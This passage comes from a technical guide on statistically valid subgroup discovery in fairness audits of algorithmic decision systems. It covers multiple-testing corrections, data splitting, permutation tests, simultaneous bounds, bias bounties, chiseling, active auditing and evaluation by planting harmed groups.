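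The method works because chance variation in one random half of the data does not carry over to the other. The worst of the 100 equal groups has a rate of 27% in the discovery sample but averages 20% in the confirmation sample, where a 5% test flags it only 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore search the discovery sample as widely as they like, and needs to correct for multiple testing only across the segments they carry forward to the confirmation sample.

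A random split protects only against chance findings. Systematic recording errors, like the badly checked claims in the previous section, appear in both samples, so a segment that reflects those errors will pass the test.

### Correcting for the segments carried forward

Suppose the auditor carries forward ten segments and gets these p-values from the confirmation sample, sorted from lowest to highest:

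| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.005, and only the first segment's p-value is below that. If each of the ten tests has at most a 0.5% chance of a false flag, the chance of any false flag is at most 5%.

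Webb prefers Holm's procedure, which gives the same protection and misses less. The lowest p-value must again be at most 0.05/10. If it is, the next must be at most 0.05/9, the one after that at most 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Here the second segment also passes, because 0.0053 is below 0.0056, but the third does not.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged segments that are false flags. For $m$ tests and a chosen rate $q$, the limit at rank $k$ is $kq/m$. The auditor finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then flags that segment and every segment with a smaller p-value. With $q = 0.05$, the last such rank is 5, so the procedure flags five segments, including the third, even though its p-value is above its limit.

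The choice of correction depends on what will happen to a flagged segment. If the auditor will investigate each one further, a few false positives are tolerable, and Benjamini-Hochberg will miss fewer real problems. Roy and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg to test many combinations of disease and patient attribute. If the auditor will publish each flag as a finding against the operator, Bonferroni or Holm is safer.

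Bonferroni and Holm also work regardless of how the tests are related. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires test statistics that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Audits can violate this condition when they compare each segment with everyone else, because a high rate in one segment raises the comparison rate for the others.

### Simulations with clustering

Holstege and colleagues checked how much these precautions matter for hierarchical bias-aware clustering, the method they used on Dutch student-grant records. They generated data sets of 1,000 records in five equal clusters, with two recorded characteristics per person, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The average harm was the same in every cluster in one scenario and rose steadily from the first cluster to the last in the other.

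Clusters that were equally harmed appeared to differ substantially when measured on the same records the program had used to form them. These differences disappeared on records held back from the clustering. When harm did vary between clusters, tests on the held-back records still detected it, though slightly less often.

Even with the data split, testing several clusters without a correction found a difference among equal clusters much more often than 5% of the time. With five independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would do so about 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction kept the false alarm rate within 5%, but it also missed more of the real differences.

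A third experiment concerned the null hypothesis, the statement that a test tries to reject. The researchers gave everyone a 50% chance of the true outcome, whatever their cluster, and trained a model to predict it. There was no real pattern to learn, but the model fitted chance patterns in the two characteristics, so its average prediction differed between clusters. A standard test of equal averages often reported a significant difference. A permutation test, which shuffles the true outcomes 1,000 times to see what differences arise when outcomes are unrelated to people's characteristics, usually did not. The standard test reported such differences much less often when the harm measure was accuracy.

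The standard test checks whether the model treats the clusters differently, which it did in this experiment. The permutation test checks whether the difference is larger than a model trained on pure noise would produce. Holstege and colleagues leave the choice to the user. For an audit of selection rates, the standard test seems the better default, since a rejection caused by noise still affects the applicant.

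These simple simulations use evenly sized clusters and normally distributed data. They are good evidence that an auditor who clusters and tests on the same records will raise false alarms, but the error rates may differ on real records.

### The price in people

Every correction makes real harm harder to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size. To find how many people a segment needs for a given power, the auditor can use a formula of the kind derived in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, which approximates the number of adverse decisions with a bell curve:

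$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the known comparison rate and $p_1$ is the segment's true rate. The value $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors above $p_0$ at which the test flags a segment, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for a power of 80%.

Suppose the comparison rate is 20% and the segment's true rate is 30%. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, so

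$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.458}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

The simpler formula given earlier would ask for 125, mainly because it assumes a two-sided test. With a Bonferroni correction, only $z_\alpha$ changes:

| Number of tests | Level for each test | $z_\alpha$ | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 109 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.326 | 173 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.291 | 290 |
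| 345 | 0.000145 | 3.624 | 337 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.327 | 633 |

The required group size grows slowly with the number of tests. A million tests require less than six times as many members as one test. Large groups usually have enough members, but small groups may not. If a segment has only 109 members, the chance of detecting its 30% rate falls from 80% with one test to about 28% with 100 tests, and to below 1% with a million.

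When the search class is finite, an auditor can avoid splitting the data by testing on every record and correcting for every group in the class. Webb found that results can remain significant after such a correction, and notes that researchers had presumed otherwise. The benefits office's plan has 345 groups, so a harmed group would need 337 members in the full data. If the office split its data in half and carried five segments forward, the group would need 173 members in the confirmation sample, or about 346 in all. The two methods require nearly the same group size, but after a split the group must also be among the five carried forward, so testing all 345 groups on all the data is the better choice for this plan.

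For the richer class of 364 million rules, correcting for every rule would raise the required group size to about 850 members, and splitting the data would require far fewer. When the auditor finds a group by clustering with many seeds and settings, the auditor cannot count the alternatives to correct for them, and so needs separate data to test the group.

### How to divide the data

Using more of the data for discovery makes the right segment more likely to reach the shortlist but less likely to pass the confirmation test, because fewer of its members are left for that test. Suppose a segment has 400 members in the full data and a true rate of 30%, against 20% for everyone else, and the auditor will carry five segments forward to confirmation. If the auditor keeps 20% of the data for confirmation, that sample includes about 80 of the segment's members, and the segment has a 47% chance of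 passing. Keeping half the data raises these figures to about 200 members and an 85% chance.

Keeping 80% for confirmation would make the test stronger still, but it would leave only 80 members of each group of this size for the search. Among 100 fairly treated groups of 80 people, the worst shows about 32% by chance, so it would typically rank above the group that is really harmed. An even split is a reasonable starting point when the groups of interest have a few hundred members.

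Holstege and colleagues kept only 20% of their 2014 data as a confirmation sample, but that was 42,920 students. The lowest minimum cluster size they tried was 5,000 students in the discovery sample, and a cluster of that size would have about 1,250 in the confirmation sample. With only a few thousand records, the same percentages would leave most clusters too small to test.

Carrying forward 50 segments instead of five also raises the number of members each one needs from 173 to 263. The auditor can shorten the shortlist by dropping segments that are too small to pass or that largely repeat another. But Webb points out that any such filter may discard a segment that would have passed.

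Splitting the data inevitably loses some efficiency, because each record is used either to find segments or to test them. Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, cite this loss as a reason to use the full sample and pull extreme estimates towards the average. The next section covers other methods that avoid a single split.

### Why small groups pay most

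Every part of this procedure works less well for small groups. Their rates vary most by chance, so chance findings about them fill much of the top of the discovery list. The split then leaves fewer of their members to test, and the correction requires stronger evidence from that smaller sample.

Even without a split or a correction, a test can detect a disadvantage in a very small group only if the results are extreme. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals for their test to detect a disadvantage. The minimum rises to eight if the system refuses 40% of people, and to nine if it refuses half.

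Crossing attributes greatly increases the number of records an auditor needs. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which six attributes, including ethnic background and nationality, produce 2,592 groups. To detect a rate of 30% against 20% in each group after a Bonferroni correction, an auditor would need about 413 members per group. Even if people were spread evenly across the groups, the confirmation sample alone would need more than a million records.

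The disparities that an audit reports depend partly on which groups happened to be large. Roy and colleagues saw this in their synthetic patients. Across 15 attributes, the size of the error-rate gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with how often the gap was statistically significant. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data for that attribute, the correlation rose to 0.78.

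*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score, the significant excess, that counts only the part of a disparity that chance can't plausibly explain. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the 200 honest part-time workers under 25 in the first section, the disparity was 6 points with an interval from about 1 to 11, so the significant excess is about 1 point. A group of 50 with the same rate would have a significant excess of zero. The score keeps small groups with noisy estimates from topping a ranking, but a zero can mean either that the group is treated equally or that it has too few people to show a disparity.

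How an audit should treat a weak result depends on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes an optimist, who presumes that a model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 50 members. Without a correction for multiple tests, the optimist objects only if the model gets 29 or fewer of them right, while the pessimist accepts the model only if it gets at least 40 right. They disagree about any result from 30 to 39. With 1,000 members, the range of disputed results is only about 5 percentage points wide.

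Under the optimist's rule, an operator benefits from having little data on a minority, because the test will rarely find anything. The pessimist's rule gives the operator a reason to collect more data, but a fair system could fail the test for years while the data accumulate. An auditor who can report "insufficient information" as a third verdict should therefore do so.

### When a developer picks the fairest result

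The selection effect can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a developer builds 20 models, each with a true gap of 10 percentage points between men and women, and measures each gap with independent errors and a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 4.4 points. If the developer releases that model and reports that figure, even in good faith, the reported gap will be less than half the true one.

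This is the discrimination-hacking mentioned earlier. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named it in *D-Hacking* after p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result becomes significant. To demonstrate it, they trained four types of model to select men and women at similar rates, using Boston mortgage records and a German credit data set. They randomly split each data set into training and test records ten times. The table gives the gap in selection rates averaged over the ten splits, and the gap on the one split where logistic regression looked fairest.

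| Model | Mortgages: average | Mortgages: one split | Credit: average | Credit: one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

On both data sets, logistic regression had the largest gap on average and the smallest on the selected split. This is more serious for the mortgage data, where its average gap was about twice that of any other model. On the credit data, the four models' average gaps were close, so choosing the wrong model would have done little harm, but the reported gap of 0.8% would still have been far too low.

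As in a search for harmed groups, the remedy is for the developer to choose a model on one set of records and report its disparity on records not used to choose it. Black and colleagues also recommend reporting confidence intervals, recording every analysis, and registering the planned tests in advance. They note that American courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not just due to chance, and argue that companies claiming their systems are fair should face comparable scrutiny.

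Testing a model on new records from the same source can't show how it will behave elsewhere. Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied the models to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0%, but this rose to 5.9% in the more rural area, more than twice the support vector machine's gap there. An operator who plans to use a system in several places therefore needs test records from each of them.

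Black and colleagues also propose that a regulator test models on records that developers never see. This makes it harder to pick a model that suits the test, but developers can eventually learn about the records if they can submit many versions and see each result. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator replace the hidden records regularly or keep several sets.

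## Drawing valid conclusions while the search continues

Several methods let an auditor use more of the records for both searching and testing than a single split allows. Each has its own requirement, such as a search that a program can repeat exactly, a list of groups fixed in advance, or a limit on what the auditor learns from each test.

### Repeating the search on data without disparities

In the previous section, the worst of 100 equally treated groups had a refusal rate of about 27%, although the true rate was 20%. A permutation test measures how bad the worst group usually looks when there is no disparity:

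1. Run the search on the real records and note the highest score it finds.
2. Shuffle the decisions among the people, so that they no longer have any connection to anyone's characteristics.
3. Run the whole search again on the shuffled records and note the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.

If $T$ is the highest score in the real data and $T_b$ is the highest score in shuffle $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

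$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With the 100 equal groups, the worst rate in a shuffled data set is also about 27% on average, so a rate of 27% in the real data is unremarkable. A group would need a rate of about 30% to be significant at the 5% level. In the benefits data, the subset scan gave part-time workers under 35 a score of 21.1. If none of 999 shuffled data sets produced a score that high, the p-value would be 0.001.

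The auditor doesn't have to count the groups searched, and the test allows for overlap between them. "Part-time" and "part-time and under 50" share most of their members, so their rates tend to rise and fall together in each shuffle. A Bonferroni correction would treat them as two separate chances of a fluke. FairTree's limit of 1.358 is based on the same idea, but it comes from a large-sample formula, so it requires no shuffling.

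The shuffle has to match what the auditor means by equal treatment. An auditor who shuffles flags among all honest claimants assumes that a fair system would flag each of them equally often. If the auditor accepts that some risk factors justify more flags, the program can shuffle only among people with similar values of those factors. To test calibration, it can simulate new outcomes from the scores, so that a person with a score of 40% has the outcome in 40% of the simulated data sets.

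The program must repeat every step that depended on the data, including any choice of settings. An auditor who picked an interesting segment by reading through the results can't repeat that judgement 999 times. The repeats also take computing time, about an hour and a half for 999 runs of SliceLine's 5.6-second search of Adult Census.

A significant result is good evidence that the system has some disparity, but weaker evidence about who is affected. Cherian and Candès object to audits that stop there. With many groups and measures, they argue, finding some disparity is hardly surprising, and a court would want to know which groups have a severe one. A significant result also doesn't show that any group's disparity exceeds a tolerance of, say, 5 points, because the test compares the data with a disparity of zero.

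### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Simultaneous bounds limit the disparity of every group in the search class, for example "this group's disparity is at least 3 points", and all of them are correct together with a stated probability. The auditor can look at every result and then report any group, because the guarantee already covers all of them.

Cherian and Candès compute these bounds with the bootstrap. The simplest version works like this:

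1. Compute the disparity $\hat\epsilon(G)$ of every group in the audit data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, returning each record after drawing it. Some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute every group's disparity in the new sample and subtract the original one.
4. Keep the largest of these differences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and find the value $t^*$ that 95% of the largest differences do not exceed.
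6. Subtract $t^*$ from each group's original disparity to get its lower bound.

The differences between the new samples and the audit data imitate the unknown differences between the audit data and the population.

This version fails when the class contains many tiny groups. Suppose a group has four honest members, one of whom the model flagged. If a new sample includes the flagged person twice and two of the others once each, the group's rate jumps from 25% to 50%. With many groups this small, one of them will produce the largest difference in almost every sample. The resulting $t^*$ could be dozens of percentage points, and the auditor would have to subtract it even from the disparity of a group with 4,500 members. The bootstrap also can't estimate $t^*$ reliably, because the rates of the smallest groups remain erratic even in a large data set.

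Cherian and Candès first stabilise the calculation by multiplying each difference by the group's share of the audit data and by its share of the new sample. Tiny groups then no longer determine the maximum. But to convert the result back into a bound, the auditor must divide by the square of the group's share, which makes the margin enormous for all but the largest groups. The full method therefore also rescales each difference before taking the maximum. The lower bound becomes

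$$\epsilon_{lb}(G) = \hat\epsilon(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{P_n(G)^2}, \qquad \hat s(G) = \max\{P_n(G),\,p_*\}^{3/2} \times sd(L)$$

Here $P_n(G)$ is the group's share of the audit data, $sd(L)$ is the standard deviation of the harm measure across everyone, and $p_*$ is a minimum share the auditor chooses, such as 1%. For groups above that minimum, the powers of $P_n(G)$ combine so that the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, as an ordinary standard error does.

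The table shows the difference for 9,000 honest claimants with a false positive rate of 10%. The assumed margin is 2 standard errors for the largest group without rescaling, and 3 standard errors for every group above the 1% minimum with rescaling.

| Share of honest claimants | Members | Standard error | Margin without rescaling | Margin with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
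| 10% | 900 | 1.0 points | 22 points | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 90 | 3.2 points | over 2,000 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.5% | 45 | 4.5 points | over 8,000 points | 38 points |

Rescaling makes the bounds slightly less precise for the largest groups but usable for most others. Groups below the minimum share still get very wide margins.

The auditor must declare the search class beforehand, and the class must have a finite VC dimension. An office that declared its 345 groups could choose any of them after seeing the results, but the bounds would not cover a cluster of letters that someone noticed later. The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one set of simulations with 100 to 1,600 records, rescaled bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 81% to 88.5% of trials.

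One of the paper's examples uses 4,000 simulated records and a model that predicts a range for each outcome. Overall, 90% of the outcomes should fall within their ranges, but the share could be lower for some values of the input. Cherian and Candès divided the input range, 0 to 5, into steps of 0.1 and computed bounds on the share for all 1,275 intervals that start and end at these dividing points. With 95% confidence, the share was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

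#### Certifying and flagging

In Cherian and Candès's method, an auditor can certify or flag a group. Certifying a group means concluding that the system performs adequately for it, for example that its disparity is below 5 points. A false certificate could leave people exposed to harm, so the method limits the probability of issuing even one. Flagging a group means concluding that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false flag less serious, so they control only the false discovery rate for flags.

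The program estimates a standard error for each disparity with the bootstrap, computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the disparity is within the tolerance, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide which groups to flag. Cherian and Candès prove that this method is valid in large samples for yes-or-no harms, even if groups overlap, as long as the comparison rate is known. Auditors usually estimate that rate from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the method to remain valid in that case, and in their tests on census data the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit.

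They applied it to COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants and 58 groups (48 in another passage of the paper) formed by crossing race, sex and age. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. Among African-American defendants, they flagged the younger groups. But they also flagged nearly every other group under 25, which suggests that the disparity affects young defendants more generally, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

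By contrast, the share of high-risk labels that proved correct was, with 90% confidence, at least 1.87 points higher for African-American than for White defendants. The flagged groups, with shares at least 5 points below average, were women, women under 25 and White women under 25. Zhang and Neill's scan had also found a group of women whose risk COMPAS overstated.

Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data before flagging groups from an infinite search class, but their bounds can cover such a class without a split.

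### Reusing a test set

Testing revised segments on the same confirmation sample can quickly produce false findings. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 people, 20% of whom the system refused, and the refusals are unrelated to anyone's characteristics. An auditor divides the sample in half by each of 100 arbitrary rules and measures the refusal rate in each half. The auditor then selects the 500 people who were most often in the half with the higher rate. Their refusal rate will be about 28%, more than four standard errors above 20%, even though the system treats them like everyone else. New people selected by the same rules would have a rate of 20%. Few auditors would do this deliberately, but repeatedly adjusting a segment to increase its measured disparity has a similar effect.

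A reusable holdout is a test set that can be queried only through an intermediary, usually a program, that limits what each answer reveals. The intermediary might add a little random noise to each rate, or report only whether a segment passed. If it answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of yeses, fewer sequences of answers are possible. For 1,000 submissions, a limit of ten yeses reduces the number of possible sequences from $2^{1000}$ to about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The next submission can depend on the test set only through the earlier answers, so a statistician can correct for every submission that any of these sequences might have led to. The sample size needed grows with the natural logarithm of the number of sequences, which is about 54 with the limit and 693 without it.

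#### Bias bounties

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses this kind of gatekeeper to let outsiders search for badly served groups. Software companies already pay "bug bounties" to people who find security flaws. In 2021, Twitter ran a week-long bias bounty for its image-cropping program, in which human judges assessed written entries. In the 2022 proposal, a program judges the entries.

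Each entry consists of a rule $g$ that defines a group and a model $h$ that makes better predictions for it. Requiring a better model screens out groups that are simply hard to predict, such as people in blurry photographs. The program then works as follows:

1. On the test set, measure the group's share $\mu$ and the amount $\Delta$ by which $h$ reduces the current model's average loss in the group.
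2. Accept the entry if $\mu \times \Delta$ is at least three-quarters of a chosen target $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, reject it.
3. After an acceptance, use $h$ for everyone in the group and the previous model for everyone else.
4. Check whether the change made predictions worse for any group accepted earlier. If so, return that group to an earlier version of the model that served it better.

With a target of 0.01, the program accepts a group that makes up 10% of the population and whose error rate falls from 30% to 20%, because the group's share times the improvement is 0.01. It rejects a 5% group with the same improvement, because the product is only 0.005. Each acceptance reduces the overall loss, so there can be at most $2/\varepsilon$ acceptances, and the organiser can cap the total prize money in advance.

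If the test set is large enough, then with high probability every accepted entry has a true product of at least $\varepsilon/2$ and every rejected one has a product below $\varepsilon$. This holds however complicated the groups are and however the entrants found them. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that a relatively small test set could support a very long programme. But the required size also grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$. For 1,000 entries and a target of 0.01, their formula requires several hundred million records, and a target of 0.05 still requires several million. Adding noise would reduce the first figure about tenfold. Few audits have that much data, so the formula is more useful as evidence that limiting feedback works than as a guide to sample size.

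The researchers also tried the idea with 83 students in 36 teams. They left out the protection against reuse and showed the teams their test set results each time. One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted changes, which reduced the model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two changes, new models for men and for women, accounted for all but 0.3 percentage points of the reduction. The final change applied to only 0.09% of people. Because the team had seen so many results, some of the late improvements may have been due to chance. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

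A bounty of this kind rewards accuracy, but an inaccurate prediction doesn't always harm the person concerned. The bounty also can't reveal a problem caused by missing data. If the records leave out the people worst affected, or lack the columns needed to predict their outcomes, no entrant can demonstrate an improvement. The check in step 4 doesn't protect groups that nobody has submitted. In one test on Oregon income data, new models for young and middle-aged people raised the error rate for Native Americans, a group nobody had submitted yet.

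#### How far reuse can go

In *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) study gatekeepers that answer every question with a number, such as a group's refusal rate. If the gatekeeper reports plain averages, the sample needed grows in proportion to the number of questions, $k$. If it adds carefully chosen noise to the averages, the sample grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so 100 times as many questions require ten times as many people. Nissim and colleagues prove that no method of this general type can do substantially better when the data have many attributes. The bias bounty can handle more questions because it reveals much less in answer to each one.

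They also show that procedures that are each safe alone can be unsafe when run on the same data, because someone who sees all the outputs may be able to find a group whose rate in the sample is far from its true rate. Some families of methods avoid this, including differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much influence on an answer. Two audit teams should therefore not run separate gatekeepers on the same test set unless both use methods known to combine safely. Sending every question through one gatekeeper is simpler.

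### Shrinking a group without looking inside it

Clinical trial researchers face a similar problem when they search for the patients who benefit most from a drug. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) starts with everyone in the candidate group and gradually removes people. At each step, the analyst may study only the people already removed. Those still in the group remain as good as a fresh random sample from it, because their outcomes did not influence its boundary.

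For the 2,400 honest claimants in the earlier example, an audit might go like this:

1. Choose a cut-off before seeing the data, such as a false positive rate of 15%.
2. Reveal a random 480 records and train a model on them to predict who gets flagged.
3. Remove the people with the lowest predicted rate from the group, reveal their records and retrain the model.
4. Repeat step 3 until the model predicts a rate above 15% for everyone who remains.
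5. Test whether the remaining group's true rate is above 15%, using its members' hidden records.

If the steps lead to part-time workers under 35, about 320 of the group's 400 members will still be hidden. At a rate of 21%, 67 of them will have been flagged, compared with 48 expected at the cut-off, for a p-value of about 0.003. An ordinary split with 480 discovery records would leave the same 320 people for the test, but the search could use only those records. Here the model also learned from the 1,600 people removed along the way.

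The analyst may also test the group at several stages and stop at the first significant result. The levels $\alpha_t$ of these tests must satisfy

$$1 - \prod_t (1-\alpha_t) \le \alpha$$

If an auditor sets an overall significance level of 5% and uses 2% on the first test, about 3.1% remains for later tests. This is slightly more than the 3% a Bonferroni correction would leave, because the method adjusts each later test for the earlier ones having found no significant result.

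For yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of reporting a group that isn't above the cut-off is at most $\alpha$, even in small samples. This assumes only that the records are independent draws from the same population. A poor prediction model can lead to a poorly chosen group, but it doesn't invalidate the test. An audit of false positive rates can therefore use this version without randomised treatment. It needs a fixed cut-off, though, so an auditor who compares the group with an average estimated from the same records must also allow for the error in that average.

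Cheng and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the size of the group it found by the group's excess over the cut-off. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a prediction model that suited the data, the best score for chiseling was 40% to 150% higher than that of the next-best method. In simulated trials with a less suitable model, the advantage was 13% to 40%.

Chiseling has practical drawbacks for auditors. Someone removed from the group can't be added back, so a bad early model can exclude part of the harmed group. The standard version returns only one group. Software must also keep the records inside the group hidden, which is impossible if the auditor has already explored the full data set.

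The version for treatment effects does depend on randomisation. Cheng and colleagues used it on 36,501 responses to an American survey that asked people about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the wording chosen at random. The second wording raised support by about 35 points on average. Chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the difference was 50 points. The calculation requires each person's chance of getting each wording. An auditor who wants to know whether a flag causes late payment has no such probabilities, because the model does not flag people at random.

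Gui, Small and Ren (2026) address that situation in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*. They match each treated person with one or more similar untreated people and, while controlling the false discovery rate, look for subgroups in which the treatment has an effect. The search uses the size of the difference within each matched set, but they reserve some of the information about its direction for the test.

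The analyst must state how strongly unrecorded characteristics might have influenced who got the treatment, by setting a limit, $\Gamma$, on how many times higher one person's odds of treatment can be than their match's. Suppose the treatment is being flagged, 100 flagged claimants are each paired with a similar unflagged one, and the flagged person waited longer for payment in 60 pairs. If $\Gamma = 1$ and flagging has no effect, either person in a pair is equally likely to wait longer, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. If $\Gamma = 2$, hidden differences alone could make the flagged person wait longer in up to two-thirds of pairs, so 60 pairs would be no evidence of an effect.

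### Correcting the size of the worst disparity

An auditor with a list of groups may want to know how badly the worst-off group really fares. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, estimate how much choosing the worst-off group has exaggerated its result. They repeat the choice many times on slightly perturbed data, giving each person a random weight. Each person's weight is the same in every group, so the results of groups that share members shift together.

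Suppose three groups have estimated disparities of 6, 5 and 4 points. The table shows three draws, with the shift in each group's estimate and the group that then looks worst.

| Draw | Group A (6 points) | Group B (5 points) | Group C (4 points) | Worst group | Its shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, giving 4 | +3, giving 8 | −2, giving 2 | B | +3 |
| 2 | +3, giving 9 | −1, giving 4 | −2, giving 2 | A | +3 |
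| 3 | −1, giving 5 | −2, giving 3 | +4, giving 8 | C | +4 |

Each group's shifts average zero, but the shift of whichever group looks worst in each draw averages 3.3 points. Subtracting this from Group A's 6 points gives a corrected disparity of 2.7 points. A real analysis uses many more draws and also computes a confidence interval from them that reflects the uncertainty about which group is worst.

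The correction requires a fixed list of groups, and the auditor must choose the worst group using the same number they will report. If a clustering program or model proposed the list, the result applies only to that list and doesn't account for how the list might have differed with other data. León and Anderson also show that the correction doesn't remove all the bias. When several groups are almost equally bad, an error about as large as the standard error can remain, and the interval is reliable only if it is wide enough to cover that error.

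León and Anderson developed the method for randomised trials, and their proofs assume randomisation. The perturbation step only requires an estimate in which each person's contribution can be measured. A false positive rate qualifies, so the same arithmetic should work for a disparity. Without random assignment, however, the corrected number describes a difference between groups, not the effect of a treatment.

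### Choosing which cases to query

All these methods start with existing records. An outside auditor may have none and need to send cases to the system's owner, who limits the number of queries or charges for each one. Active auditing uses earlier answers to choose the next query.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor has a pool of people's characteristics but not the model's decisions on them. The auditor's program, ALeBi, queries the model to compare how it treats people from different protected groups. It estimates the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups and points to the kinds of cases where the gap is large or small.

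The guarantee concerns the number of queries needed to estimate that gap within a margin $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$. Two numbers describe how complicated the possible comparisons are. One is a dimension $d$, similar in purpose to the VC dimension. The other is the star number, which measures how many comparisons could each hide a difference that no other query would reveal. Leaving aside constant factors, the program never needs more than about

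$$n = \frac{d + \log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

queries, and far fewer if the star number is small. For example, with $d = 10$, a star number of 10, a margin of 5 points and an error probability of 5%, the formula for $n$ gives 288 and the better bound about 80. Halving the margin doubles the first figure to 576 but raises the second only to about 92. If the star number is large, the saving disappears.

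The auditor must name the groups in advance, using a single protected attribute that places each person in exactly one group, so the method can't discover an unexpected segment the way a subset scan or clustering can. It measures gaps in selection rates and doesn't use true outcomes, so it can't find differences in false positive rates. The auditor must also assume that the model belongs to a known class.

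Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who tries to hide unfairness by changing some answers as the auditor's estimate develops. A more robust version of the program uses some extra queries to provide a similar guarantee, as long as the chance that the owner corrupts any part of an answer stays below one half. An owner who falsifies most answers can still defeat the audit.

### Matching the method to the audit

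| Situation | Suitable method | What the auditor must fix first |
|---|---|---|
| A program can repeat the whole search, and the question is whether any disparity exists | Permutation of the maximum | The search, its settings and the meaning of equal treatment |
| The auditor wants to examine many groups and report on any of them | Simultaneous bounds | The search class and the smallest share that gets a usable bound |
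| Many people will test ideas on the same records | Reusable holdout or bias bounty | The type of feedback, the passing standard and the number of submissions |
| Records are scarce, and one harmed group would be enough | Chiseling | The cut-off and the overall significance level |
| The auditor needs the size of the worst disparity on a list | Selection-aware interval | The list and the rule for choosing the worst group |
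| An outsider must limit queries to a model and knows which groups to compare | Active auditing | The protected groups and the class of possible models |
| The search involved human judgement or many informal attempts | A single split with an untouched confirmation sample | The final segments, before opening that sample |

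## How discovery methods are evaluated

Auditors can't tell from real audit data which search methods find the groups a system harms, because nobody has a complete list of those groups. Researchers therefore set up tests in which they know at least some of the harmed groups.

### Planting a harmed group

The most common test is to plant a harm in a copy of the data, as an auditor might do to tune a clustering method. The researcher runs the search and compares the segment $S$ it returns with the planted group $G$:

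$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of the segment's members who belong to the planted group. Recall is the share of the planted group that the segment contains.

Suppose a researcher plants extra wrongful flags among the 400 part-time workers under 35 in the benefits office's data. The search returns a segment of 400 people, 200 of whom belong to the planted group, so precision and recall are both 50%. The table compares this segment with two others the search might have returned.

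| Segment returned | Members | From the planted group | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half inside the planted group | 400 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone under 35 | 1,200 | 400 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Part-time workers aged 18 to 24 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

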